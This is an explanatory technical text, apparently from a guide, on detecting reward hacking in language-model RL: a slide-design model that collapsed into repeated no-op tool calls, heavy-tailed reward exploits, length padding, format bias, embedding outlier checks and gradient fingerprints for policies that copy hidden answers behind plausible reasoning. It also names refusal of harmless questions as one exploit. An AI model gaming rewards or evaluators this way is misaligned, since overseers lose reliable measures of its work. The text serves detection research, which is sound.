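Even a careful reader of training logs can easily misinterpret the spread of rewards, as a training run on slide presentations shows. *Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to research, write and design slides. The model had 14 tools and up to 35 turns per presentation. The reward combined the change in slide quality with 0.01 for each successful action, −0.02 for each failed one and 0.1 for finishing the presentation. Outputs that the software could not parse or execute received larger penalties.

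The review_deck tool reports the current state of the slides and always succeeds. Calling it earned a reward of 0.01 without changing anything, while the tools that produced slides could fail. The table shows the reward during the run.

| Steps | Average reward | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | −1.188 | −0.750 |
| 50–99 | −0.953 | −1.125 | −0.750 |
| 100–149 | −0.933 | −1.188 | −0.625 |
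| 150–199 | −0.655 | −1.063 | −0.250 |
| 200–249 | −0.593 | −0.875 | −0.188 |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | −0.750 | −0.063 |
| 300–349 | −0.238 | −0.688 | 0.000 |
| 350–399 | −0.125 | −0.375 | 0.000 |
| 400–449 | −0.105 | −0.313 | 0.000 |
| 500 and later | −0.08 to −0.13 | −0.375 | 0.000 |

At step 200, the model completed 46 of 48 test presentations with an average quality of 0.724 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 34 presentations and 0.544 before training. At step 300, it completed none and scored zero for quality. It took two useful actions and then called review_deck for the remaining 33 turns. By step 1,000, it called the tool on all 35 turns, which earned a total reward of 0.35 and produced no slides. The average training reward kept improving as the model went from its best performance to completing no presentations.

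Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam tested their model and found that the high variance of the rewards around step 300 came from remnants of the original model's behaviour, not from new skills. They had first taken it for healthy diversity. The highest rewards, at 0.000, were successful calls to review_deck. This fits the worked example above, where the spread is widest when old and new behaviour are about equally common. A large spread can therefore mean that an exploit has replaced about half of the original behaviour.

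The range of rewards later narrowed, but too late to serve as a warning. The gap between the lowest and highest reward stayed near 0.69 from step 200 to step 349, then shrank to between 0.3 and 0.4. By then, the model at step 300 had already failed every test presentation. These ranges are a rough guide, since they don't show the spread within each prompt's group. A check on the share of scores at the maximum would also have missed the collapse, because the rewards gathered just below zero and good slides could earn more than that. Catching the collapse would require a check for scores gathering at any value.

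Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam name two causes besides the bonus for calls that cannot fail. The run had no KL penalty, and it sampled only two rollouts per prompt. With two rollouts, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the scores are equal, so a safe call that scores slightly higher than a failed attempt at a slide gets as much reinforcement as a large improvement would. The researchers did not test the three causes separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

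### Long tails

Some reward models have no upper limit on their scores, so a few outputs can score far above the rest. How often this happens depends on the tail of the distribution. A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Otherwise the tail is light, as in the normal distribution.

The difference becomes large at high values. If the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³, a heavy tail, one score in 1,000 exceeds 10 and one in 8,000 exceeds 20. With an exponential tail, which still counts as light, about one in 22,000 exceeds 10 and one in 485 million exceeds 20.

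Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed why a heavy tail matters when a policy is trained with a KL penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to its starting point, where the reward model's errors are hopefully small. They treat the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error, and proved that if the reward has a heavy tail, some policies can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero.

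The proof shifts a little probability to extremely high scores. With the 1/x³ tail, raising the share of outputs that score above 100 from one in a million to 1% increases the average reward by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. Raising the share that score above 10,000 to only 0.01% gives about the same gain at a divergence of about 0.002, and the divergence keeps shrinking at higher thresholds. With the exponential tail, raising the same two shares to 1% and 0.01% adds about 1 to the average reward in each case, and the divergence stays close to 1.

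Such a policy behaves almost the same as the original on nearly every prompt, so its average quality hardly changes if quality has a light tail. The reward comes from rare outputs with enormous scoring errors. The average KL divergence and a small random sample of outputs would both look normal, although the log would contain a few extreme scores.

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. If the penalty is a fixed multiple of the divergence, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow. They expect the problem to be more likely when the software caps the divergence or adjusts the penalty to hit a target. The problem cannot occur if the reward has an upper limit.

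They also proved that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets quality grow without limit. But independence probably fails in practice, because the features that raise the error may also lower the quality. They give an example in which the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for ever higher rewards leaves average quality no better than at the start. They attribute the earlier finding that true quality declines when a policy optimises a reward model too far to this kind of dependence. A light tail in the scores therefore doesn't rule out exploitation.

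Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models to see which case applies: a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. They compared the sorted scores with those expected from normal and exponential distributions, and applied the Hill estimator, which measures how far the top scores spread out on a logarithmic scale and settles at a stable value if the tail is heavy.

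The Pythia scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama text. An outlier made the shape of Starling's score distribution for random tokens ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences raised Starling's score from an average of 0.33 to 2.24, but the Llama model would almost never write the sequence it found. Using that sequence in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out higher scores elsewhere.

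*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that common open-source reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. To study heavy tails, the researchers had to create them by raising the absolute value of each score to a power and keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and 3 becomes 6,561. The order of the answers stays the same, which shows that the weight of a tail depends on the scale of the scores as well as on the evaluator's preferences.

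They trained a small Qwen model on these scores with GRPO and a KL penalty, and scored its answers with a stronger reward model not used in training. With the transformed scores, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises large changes in the probability of individual outputs, removed the collapse. The stronger reward model only approximates true quality and may have its own flaws.

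GRPO limits the advantage an extreme score can receive, but such a score still shrinks the differences between the other answers' advantages. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed √7, or about 2.65, however high the score. If one answer scores thousands and the other seven score between 0 and 1, the seven all receive almost the same advantage, about −0.38. Differences in quality among the seven then have almost no effect on the update, which mainly makes the extreme answer more likely.

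In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the scores unchanged but fed the policy's tokens directly to the reward model, without the prompt. The policy could then find meaningless token patterns with very high scores. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's. As the training reward kept growing, a separate reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell. Exploitation can thus produce a heavy tail even if the reward model has a light one on ordinary text, so measuring the tail once before training isn't enough. The setup was artificial, however, and a policy whose answers reach the reward model as normal text, along with the prompt, may never find such patterns.

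## When does a change in length or formatting point to an exploit?

A policy may write longer answers because the evaluator overrates them or because the task needs more explanation. It may add headings because a judge favours them or because they help readers. Measuring these features shows only that they have changed. To identify an exploit, an engineer also has to check whether the evaluator rewards the feature itself or something useful that comes with it.

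### Counting features and measuring drift

The usual features are the number of tokens, bullet points and headings in an output, the share of its three-word phrases that occur more than once, and its opening words. Each takes a few lines of code to compute. Counting bullets and headings per 100 words works best, because longer answers have room for more of them. An answer that grows from 200 words with two bullets to 600 words with six is longer but no more heavily formatted.

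For lengths, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two whole distributions instead of two averages. For any length x, let F_ref(x) be the share of reference outputs with at most x tokens, and let F_now(x) be the same share among current outputs. The test uses the largest gap between the two shares at any length:

D = max |F_now(x) − F_ref(x)|

If 70% of the reference outputs have at most 300 tokens but only 45% of the current ones do, D is at least 0.25. With n outputs in one sample and m in the other, D exceeds 1.36 × √((n + m) / nm) by chance alone about 5% of the time. For two samples of 512 independent outputs, that threshold is 0.085, so the test would raise an alarm.

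As with the batch mean, the threshold must be higher when many outputs answer the same question. If the 512 outputs answer only 32 questions, and the question largely determines the answer's length, the threshold rises to about 0.34, so a gap of 0.25 could be chance. Using a fixed set of questions again removes most of this problem. In very large samples, even a shift of a few tokens becomes statistically significant, so the size of D is a better guide than its p-value.

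Categories, such as types of opening, need a different measure. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with the average of both. If p is a category's share of the reference outputs, q its share of the current ones, and m the average of p and q, then

JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where each sum runs over all the categories. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when the current outputs contain a category that the reference never did, as they would after the policy picked up a new habit.

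For example, suppose 80% of reference outputs begin with the answer, 15% restate the question, and 5% open with a compliment such as "Great question". If the shares change to 50%, 15% and 35%, the divergence is about 0.12. With 512 independent outputs on each side, chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.001. Chance produces a much larger divergence when there are many rare categories. If the openings fell evenly into 200 categories, two samples of 512 from the same policy would differ by more than 0.15 on average, so rare categories are best merged before computing the divergence.

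Tracking more features also produces more false alarms. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm each time they run. Counting "feel free" would have shown one of the CHERRL word biases spreading, but an engineer who didn't know to look for that phrase might have had to test 10,000 phrases. With a 1% false-alarm rate, those tests would flag about 100 harmless phrases.

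### Splitting a reward gain by length

Neither statistic uses the scores. To connect a change in length to the reward, an engineer can sort the outputs into length bands and measure how much of the reward gain came from outputs moving into higher-scoring bands.

Suppose short outputs score 0.4 on average and long ones 0.6. If the share of long outputs rises from 30% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.46 to 0.56, although the policy scores no better at either length. The reward curve shows the gain but not that it came entirely from the change in length.

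In practice, scores within the bands usually change too. The total gain then splits exactly into two parts:

part due to length = Σ (change in the band's share × the band's average score)

part within bands = Σ (the band's average share × change in the band's score)

Here, "average" means the midpoint of the values before and after. If both bands in the example also improve by 0.05, the reward rises to 0.61. Of the 0.15 gain, 0.10 comes from length and 0.05 from improvement within the bands.

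Another method is to fit a straight line to score against length and subtract it, but the relationship is often curved. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. The predicted score rose almost linearly for short answers, flattened for longer ones and sometimes declined slightly for the longest. A straight line would therefore misjudge the effect of length at one end or the other, whereas length bands don't assume any particular shape.

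The bands can be too wide or too narrow. With only two bands, an increase from 600 to 2,000 tokens may fall entirely within the upper one, and the calculation would count any resulting gain as a gain within bands. Very narrow bands may contain outputs from only one of the two policies, which leaves nothing to compare. Both policies also need to answer the same questions, because harder questions tend to need longer answers.

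### How much of the gain was length in 2023

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used this kind of split to examine reinforcement learning with reward models. They started from versions of Llama 7B that had already learned from example answers, and trained them with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older relative of GRPO. The three settings differed in where the preferences came from:

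- WebGPT: people compared long answers to general questions.
- Stack: upvotes decided between two answers to a technical question on Stack Exchange.
- RLCD: a language model wrote conversational replies under instructions to be helpful or unhelpful, and the reply to the first instruction counted as the better one.

The table shows the reward gain measured within 20-token bands of output length. The share due to length is calculated as the remainder.

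| Setting | Average tokens, before and after | Total reward gain | Gain within bands | Share due to length | Same share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 98% | 85% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 47% | 43% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 73% | 81% |

The last column is a check on the one before it. In WebGPT and Stack, few outputs from the trained policy were as short as the original ones, so the length bands had little overlap. A stronger penalty allowed a fairer comparison by keeping the policy closer to its starting lengths. Length still accounted for most of the gain in WebGPT and RLCD. Stack may have depended less on length because its answers were already close to the maximum length.

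The reward models' tendency to score longer answers higher could also be measured directly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 in WebGPT, 0.55 in Stack and 0.67 in RLCD. An engineer can compute this correlation from any training log that keeps individual scores. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the effect of question difficulty, and the method works equally well for bullets or headings. However, the correlation can't show whether the longer answers deserved their scores.

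Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The length targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators (language models prompted to choose between two answers) preferred the policies trained on these targets to the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons. They preferred the policies trained on the real reward models in 58%, 58% and 63%. On this measure, training on a length target worked about as well as training on the reward models.

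If the simulated annotators also favoured long answers, that would explain only part of the result. In WebGPT, the length-trained policy's answers averaged 118 tokens. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens, yet the annotators preferred those answers only 48% of the time. Training on length without a KL penalty also worked less well in two of the three settings. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. If so, a policy can improve even when the reward measures only length, and a gain "due to length" may be a real improvement.

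These were small models with fairly weak reward models. The one for WebGPT agreed with the human choice only 61.5% of the time. Part of the bias came from the preference data, where the longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs. In Stack, balancing the training pairs by length produced a policy whose answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy's. Balancing did not remove the bias in RLCD, where the correlation between length and reward stayed at 0.62.

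### When answers doubled in length in 2026

The problem persists with newer models and reward models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models for chat with GRPO and a reward model from 2025. They compared ordinary training with a version that multiplied each answer's reward by a smaller factor the longer the answer was relative to others in its group.

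The researchers tested the policies on Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval, two sets of prompts where LLM judges compare answers. The AlpacaEval score includes a statistical correction for length, but their Arena-Hard score does not.

| Model | Arena-Hard tokens | Arena-Hard score | AlpacaEval tokens | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1,171 | 77.2 | 778 | 50.2 |
| After ordinary GRPO | 2,343 | 90.6 | 1,670 | 53.5 |
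| After length-adjusted GRPO | 1,178 | 92.8 | 765 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 1,139 | 66.6 | 737 | 40.1 |
| After ordinary GRPO | 2,374 | 85.8 | 1,993 | 33.9 |
| After length-adjusted GRPO | 1,377 | 85.9 | 859 | 44.1 |

Li and colleagues describe the ordinary runs as severe reward hacking. The evidence supports this description for the 4B model, whose score rose by 19 points on the test without a length correction and fell by 6 on the test with one.

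The 8B model is a less clear case. Its answers also doubled in length, but its score rose on both tests, including by 3.3 points after the length correction. The policy seems to have both improved and padded its answers. The length-adjusted run scored slightly higher still with answers about as long as the original ones, so most of the extra thousand tokens probably added nothing to quality. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on Arena-Hard lengths would have flagged both models about equally strongly, although only one got worse on the corrected measure. All of these scores come from LLM judges, so they may not match what human readers would have preferred.

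### When longer answers are better

In mathematics, a verifier usually checks only the final answer, so a long solution and a short one with the same result receive the same score. If answers still grow longer, the likely reason is that longer reasoning reaches the correct result more often. In the R1-Zero run, for example, answers lengthened as accuracy rose.

Splitting the results by length band can't distinguish such a run from padding. In the earlier example, suppose 0.4 and 0.6 are the shares of short and long solutions that are correct. If the policy learns to work through problems more fully and its share of long solutions rises from 30% to 80% as a result, its reward rises from 0.46 to 0.56. The calculation attributes the whole gain to length, as it would if a reward model overrated long answers.

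Shortening the answers and seeing whether accuracy falls is more informative. Li and colleagues made this comparison by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in several ways for 800 steps, including two runs with a fixed length limit.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
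| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Length-adjusted GRPO | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

On AIME 2024, a difficult competition for school students, the limits lowered scores by 6 to 8.5 percentage points. On the easier problems in MATH500, the stricter limit cut tokens by three quarters and lowered the score by less than one point. The model therefore seems to have needed much of its length on hard problems but little on easy ones. Some of the length was unnecessary even on AIME, since the length-adjusted run used about a third fewer tokens than ordinary GRPO and scored higher. The fixed limits may also have harmed training in other ways, so the drop in scores doesn't measure exactly how much the extra reasoning helped.

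Within a single run, answers can even get shorter on one benchmark and longer on another. After 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO, the same model's answers on AIME 2024 had shortened from 16,531 to 13,054 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 39.6%. Its answers on MATH500 had lengthened from 5,399 to 7,138 tokens, while accuracy rose by only 1.7 points. An average over both sets could hide these changes, so a length check should at least report easy and hard prompts separately. The added length on MATH500 was mostly wasteful, but that isn't reward exploitation if the answers are correct.

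### Changing the format to see whether the score moves

An engineer can test a judge or reward model directly by rewriting an output and scoring it again. If removing the bullet points lowers the score while the meaning stays the same, the evaluator was rewarding the bullets.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turned this idea into an automatic check. For each output, the software makes five versions with a different format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullets or removing headings. It also makes five versions that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key points. Let F be the average loss of score from changing the format, and C the average loss from changing the content. The check computes

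G = F / (F + C + a tiny constant)

and flags the output if G exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.6. They give two examples. A repetitive answer full of bullets and headings scored 8.2 out of 10 from the judge and 5.1 from people. Changing its format cost 0.31, while changing its content raised the score by 0.12. A clear summary scored 8.1 from the judge and 7.9 from people. It lost 0.08 from the change of format and 0.15 from the change of content, so G was about 0.35 and the check passed it.

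To avoid changing the meaning, the software accepts a rewritten version only if its embedding is close to the original's and a language model judges that each text implies the other. About 94% of the format changes passed both checks. When a change failed, the false-alarm rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%.

The experiments used two sizes of Llama 3 model and two LLM judges on four tasks, including summarisation and answering questions with citations. Half the runs used reinforcement learning, and the other half trained the models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Human raters labelled 1,200 response pairs, and about 17% of cases were exploits. The researchers combined the stress test with two other detectors, one that tracks the correlation between judge and human scores and one that flags correct answers with invalid reasoning.

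| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 52.1% | 54.8% |
| Bullets and headings | 55.8% | 57.2% |
| Combination without the stress test | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| Combination with the stress test | 71.7% | 75.2% |

Even a simple count such as length was three times as precise as flagging outputs at random, which would give a precision of about 17%. The stress test added about four points to the other two detectors and depended little on the kind of rewrite used. With new kinds, such as reordering sentences or changing the level of formality, precision fell only from 71.7% to 69.4% at the same threshold.

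In their abstract, Akter and colleagues report higher figures, a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%. These match the results for one of the 32 experimental conditions, in which the smaller model learned to summarise with GPT-4 as the judge. The abstract also credits the stress test with 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on games, simulated robots and similar environments, but those figures are for a combination of six other detectors, none of which rewrites anything. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures for those six detectors.

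Some details are hard to reconcile. The researchers report an AUROC of 53.4% for length and 73.4% for the stress test, but they also report 53.4% as the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of the length baseline and 73.4% as the F1 score of the full combination. They report that alarms typically come three checkpoints before people notice a decline in quality. In their summarisation example, the alarms came at checkpoints 3 and 4, but the published procedure uses the first five checkpoints for calibration and raises no alarms during them.

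The formula also has weaknesses. G is supposed to lie between 0 and 1, but the bullet-heavy example gives about 1.6 because C is negative. C is also hard to interpret. It is meant to show how much the score depends on content, but the software rejects content changes that alter the meaning. A good answer should keep most of its score after a faithful paraphrase, so G can be high even if the format matters only slightly. A high G also doesn't prove that the formatting was useless. Headings can help a reader, and Akter and colleagues suggest that this is why detection was somewhat less accurate on instruction-following tasks.

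Padding needs a separate test. The format changes keep the number of tokens within 5% of the original, so they can't show how length affects the judge's score. Extracting the key points shortens an answer, but the check treats any resulting drop in score as sensitivity to content. A padded answer could therefore receive a low G if the judge favours length. A more direct test would remove only the repetition, confirm that no information was lost, and score the shorter answer.

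Such tests reportedly take 0.8 seconds per output, so testing all 512 rollouts in a step would take almost seven minutes. It makes more sense to test a sample at occasional checkpoints. The reported overhead was 2.1% of training time.

Used alone, the stress test found 76% of the exploits that depended on formatting. It found only 18% of fabricated citations, 14% of confident falsehoods and 12% of answers that merely agreed with the user. A judge that accepts an invented citation in a bulleted list will usually accept it in a paragraph too, so changing the format barely changes the score. The correlation tracker caught 67% to 71% of those three kinds of exploit, but it needs human ratings, which the training record doesn't contain.

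## Do exploiting outputs form clusters in embedding space?

Counting words and headings only reveals changes in features that someone thought to count. An embedding represents the whole output, so a check on embeddings could detect a pattern that nobody anticipated.

An exploit might be present when high-scoring outputs have become unusually similar to each other, or when outputs lie far from anything the reference model produced. Either pattern can occur without the other. If the policy opens every answer with the same compliment, its outputs move closer together but remain near ordinary text. If it finds many kinds of gibberish that a reward model scores too highly, its outputs move far from the reference model's but may not resemble each other.

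### Measuring a loss of variety

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Averaging it over all pairs of outputs measures the variety of a batch. A batch of 512 outputs has 130,816 pairs, but there is a shortcut. Scale each of the N embeddings to length 1, average them, and let R be the length of that average. Then

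average pairwise similarity = (N × R² − 1) / (N − 1)

The average similarity between pairs of outputs rises slowly when a new exploit starts to spread. Suppose two ordinary outputs have a similarity of 0.3 on average, and two outputs that use the same exploit have a similarity of 0.9. If a fraction q of the outputs uses the exploit, the average is 0.3 + 0.6q², because only pairs in which both outputs use it become more similar. The average is still 0.31 when 10% of outputs use the exploit. It reaches 0.35 at 30%, 0.45 at 50% and 0.79 at 90%.

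Looking only at high-scoring outputs makes the check more sensitive. If 10% of outputs use the exploit and all of them are in the top fifth by score, they make up half of that fifth. The average similarity between outputs in that fifth is then 0.45, compared with 0.31 for the whole batch.

However, successful training also reduces variety. If a policy tries sixteen approaches to a problem and only one works, GRPO makes that one more likely, and the policy may eventually use it in all sixteen answers. Correct answers to a question also tend to resemble each other more than wrong ones do, so high-scoring outputs can be similar without any exploit. A batch with many geometry problems will also look less varied than a mixed one. A better test compares answers to the same question, with the reference model's answers as the baseline.

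The check works best for exploits that replace most of the output. The policy that wrote only openers such as "Thought process:" and the one that called review_deck on every turn would each have produced outputs with an average similarity close to 1. Mentioning a goblin in a long answer would probably change the answer's embedding very little.

### A reward model with a bottleneck

Whether exploits lie far from the reference outputs depends on what the embedding retains. General text embeddings mostly reflect topic and wording, which vary widely between harmless outputs. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead used the internal representation of a reward model they designed to discard such details.

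An ordinary reward model is a language model with an extra layer that turns its final internal state into a score. InfoRM adds an intermediate step in which an encoder reduces the prompt and answer to a short list of numbers (128 or 256 in the later version of the method). For each number, the encoder produces a mean and a standard deviation, and the software samples a value from the normal distribution they define. A small decoder network then computes the reward from the sampled values.

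Training maximises the following quantity over pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

log σ(preferred answer's reward − rejected answer's reward) − β × information cost

The function σ turns the difference in rewards into a probability, so the first term is largest when the model confidently predicts the right preference. The information cost is the KL divergence between the encoder's distributions and standard normal distributions, added up over all the numbers for both answers. For a single number with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

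cost = ½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

A number that carries no information about the answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and incurs no penalty. One that records a feature precisely, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, incurs a penalty of about 3.8. The encoder therefore keeps a detail only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh the penalty. The constant β sets how heavily the penalty counts against that improvement. A value of 0.1 worked best in the researchers' tests.

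The bottleneck removes details that don't help predict the preference labels, but it doesn't account for why a detail helps. If annotators preferred longer answers, length would still help predict their labels. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model, so the method seems to reduce this bias, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

### The Cluster Separation Index

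Miao and colleagues noticed that the exploiting outputs usually lay outside the region that InfoRM's encoder assigned to the reference model's outputs. To track this during training, they calculated a Cluster Separation Index in three steps:

1. Group the policy's outputs with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points with enough close neighbours and doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
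2. Find the centre of each cluster and measure its ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance to the nearest reference output.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of outputs in the cluster, and add up the results.

Suppose 900 outputs form a cluster whose centre is 0.5 from the nearest reference output, and another 100 form a cluster whose centre is 9 away. The index is 450 + 900 = 1,350. If all 1,000 were in the nearer cluster, the index would be 500.

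In a run with an ordinary reward model on prompts asking for help, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It stayed much lower in a run that used InfoRM as the reward model. Outliers appeared in plots of the same embeddings when the index jumped, but this is weak confirmation because the index measures those outliers.

The index also has no natural threshold. It doubles if the engineer samples twice as many outputs from the same distribution, and its units depend on the encoder. The published formula doesn't count outputs that DBSCAN leaves outside every cluster, so scattered exploits could go undetected. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the check has some delay and requires running the policy on test prompts.

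### From distances to p-values

The same six researchers replaced the index in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. The new measure, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), is the share of outputs with a p-value below a level such as 0.01. The p-values come from three steps:

1. Run InfoRM's encoder on outputs from the reference model and from the current policy.
2. Estimate the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the reference embeddings. The covariance records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
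3. For each of the policy's outputs, with embedding x, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), and use the chi-squared distribution to turn it into a p-value.

If the numbers are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation in standard deviations. For example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5 among the reference outputs. Output A differs from the mean only in the first number, by 10, and output B differs only in the second, by 3. A is farther from the mean in Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1, while B's is 36. If the reference distribution is normal, 61% of reference outputs have a Mahalanobis distance at least as large as A's, but only about one in 66 million has one as large as B's.

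The chi-squared distribution gives these probabilities because it describes the sum of squares of independent standard normal variables, one for each number in the embedding.

With a threshold of 0.01, about 10 out of 1,000 unchanged outputs should fall below it, with a standard deviation of about 3. A count of 14 is weak evidence of a shift, since chance produces at least that many about one time in seven. A count of 60 is far more than chance would produce and shows a real shift. As with lengths, the count must exceed 10 by a wider margin when many outputs answer the same question.

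This reasoning also depends on accurate p-values, which are hard to get with so many numbers. A covariance for 128 numbers contains 8,256 separate values. If an engineer estimates it from 1,000 reference outputs, the test will flag about 14% of new outputs from the unchanged model instead of 1%, even if the distribution is perfectly normal. With 10,000 reference outputs, it will flag about 1.4%. In the first case, 60 flags per 1,000 would be fewer than the unchanged model normally produces. The remedy is to leave some reference outputs out of the estimates and measure how many of them the test flags.

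The method also makes the data look more normal than they are. According to a footnote, a filter keeps only outputs within a high-probability region around the centre. Removing the most distant reference outputs shrinks the estimated spread, so ordinary outputs appear farther from the centre. If each output were represented by two normally distributed numbers, discarding the outermost 5% of reference outputs would raise the share of unchanged outputs flagged from 1% to 2%. If the discarded outputs were unusual but legitimate, the method would now flag similar outputs from the policy. Another footnote mentions, but doesn't identify, an extra transformation of the embeddings that makes exploits easier to distinguish.

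Finally, the test can miss an exploit that affects only one aspect of the output. With 128 numbers, an unchanged output has a squared distance of about 128, and the threshold for a p-value of 0.01 is about 168. Suppose an exploit shifts outputs by four standard deviations in only one direction. A test of that direction alone would flag 92% of these outputs, but the full test would flag only about 10%, because normal variation in the other 127 directions hides the shift.

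### Four models, fifteen datasets and one judge

The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained each model on a mixture of ordinary requests and prompts that invite harmful answers, then examined its outputs on prompts from fifteen datasets. For every combination of model and dataset, exploiting outputs were clear outliers in InfoRM's embedding space, while the policy's other outputs stayed close to those of the reference model. With an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers was low early in training and rose sharply later.

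The result is consistent, although the fifteen datasets supplied test prompts rather than separate training runs. The evidence is mostly two-dimensional maps and histograms of the distances. The maps come from t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points together but can distort the gaps between groups, so the histograms are more informative. The histograms show separation, but a reader can't calculate recall or precision from them.

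The labels are a bigger concern because GPT-4 identified exploits using three criteria: severe repetition, refusing harmless questions out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. All three failures are obvious in the text and are the kind most likely to move an output far from normal writing. The results therefore show that the distance detects conspicuous failures, but they are little evidence of whether it detects invented citations, flattery or plausible wrong answers, which GPT-4 was not looking for. Counting repeated phrases might have found many of the repetitive outputs with far less effort.

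Another judgement by GPT-4 offers some support. GPT-4 preferred the policies trained with an ordinary reward model less often late in training, when the share of outliers was high. This is a separate measurement of quality over time, but GPT-4's biases could affect both results.

In the embedding space of an ordinary reward model, the outputs were more spread out, and outliers did not reliably correspond to exploits. An engineer therefore can't expect the same results when computing distances from whatever reward model is already in use. The policy can still train on an ordinary reward model, as it did in these runs, but measuring the distances requires training a second model with a bottleneck.

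The other comparison was between distance measures, using Llama 2 7B on one dataset, AlpacaFarm. The Euclidean distances of exploiting and harmless outputs overlapped heavily, and the cosine distances of all outputs were close to zero. Only the Mahalanobis distance separated exploiting from harmless outputs. One likely reason is that the exploits differed mainly in directions in which normal outputs vary little, as output B does in the example. The finding raises doubts about the 2024 index, which relied on Euclidean distance, though measuring from the centres of clusters may have removed some of the noise.

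The experiments offer some evidence that ordinary improvement doesn't always trigger the check, since most of the outputs GPT-4 labeled harmless stayed near the reference. But these were short chat answers from models that could already chat. A model learning to reason at length, as R1-Zero did, could move much farther from its starting point without exploiting the reward.

### Clustering by gradient

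Some exploits leave hardly any trace in the text. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics and programming tasks whose prompts contained the answer in disguise, for instance as a problem ID. The policy could copy the answer and still write plausible reasoning. In a third task, which used multiple-choice logic problems, the policy could earn the reward by guessing.

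Their method represents each output by a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that output more likely. The idea is that copying and solving involve different internal computations, and so call for different changes. The calculation has several steps:

1. Select the five layers of the model that change its internal representation the most.
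2. Attach small trainable modules to these layers and compute the gradient for those modules only.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers by random projection and scale the result to length 1. This is the output's fingerprint.
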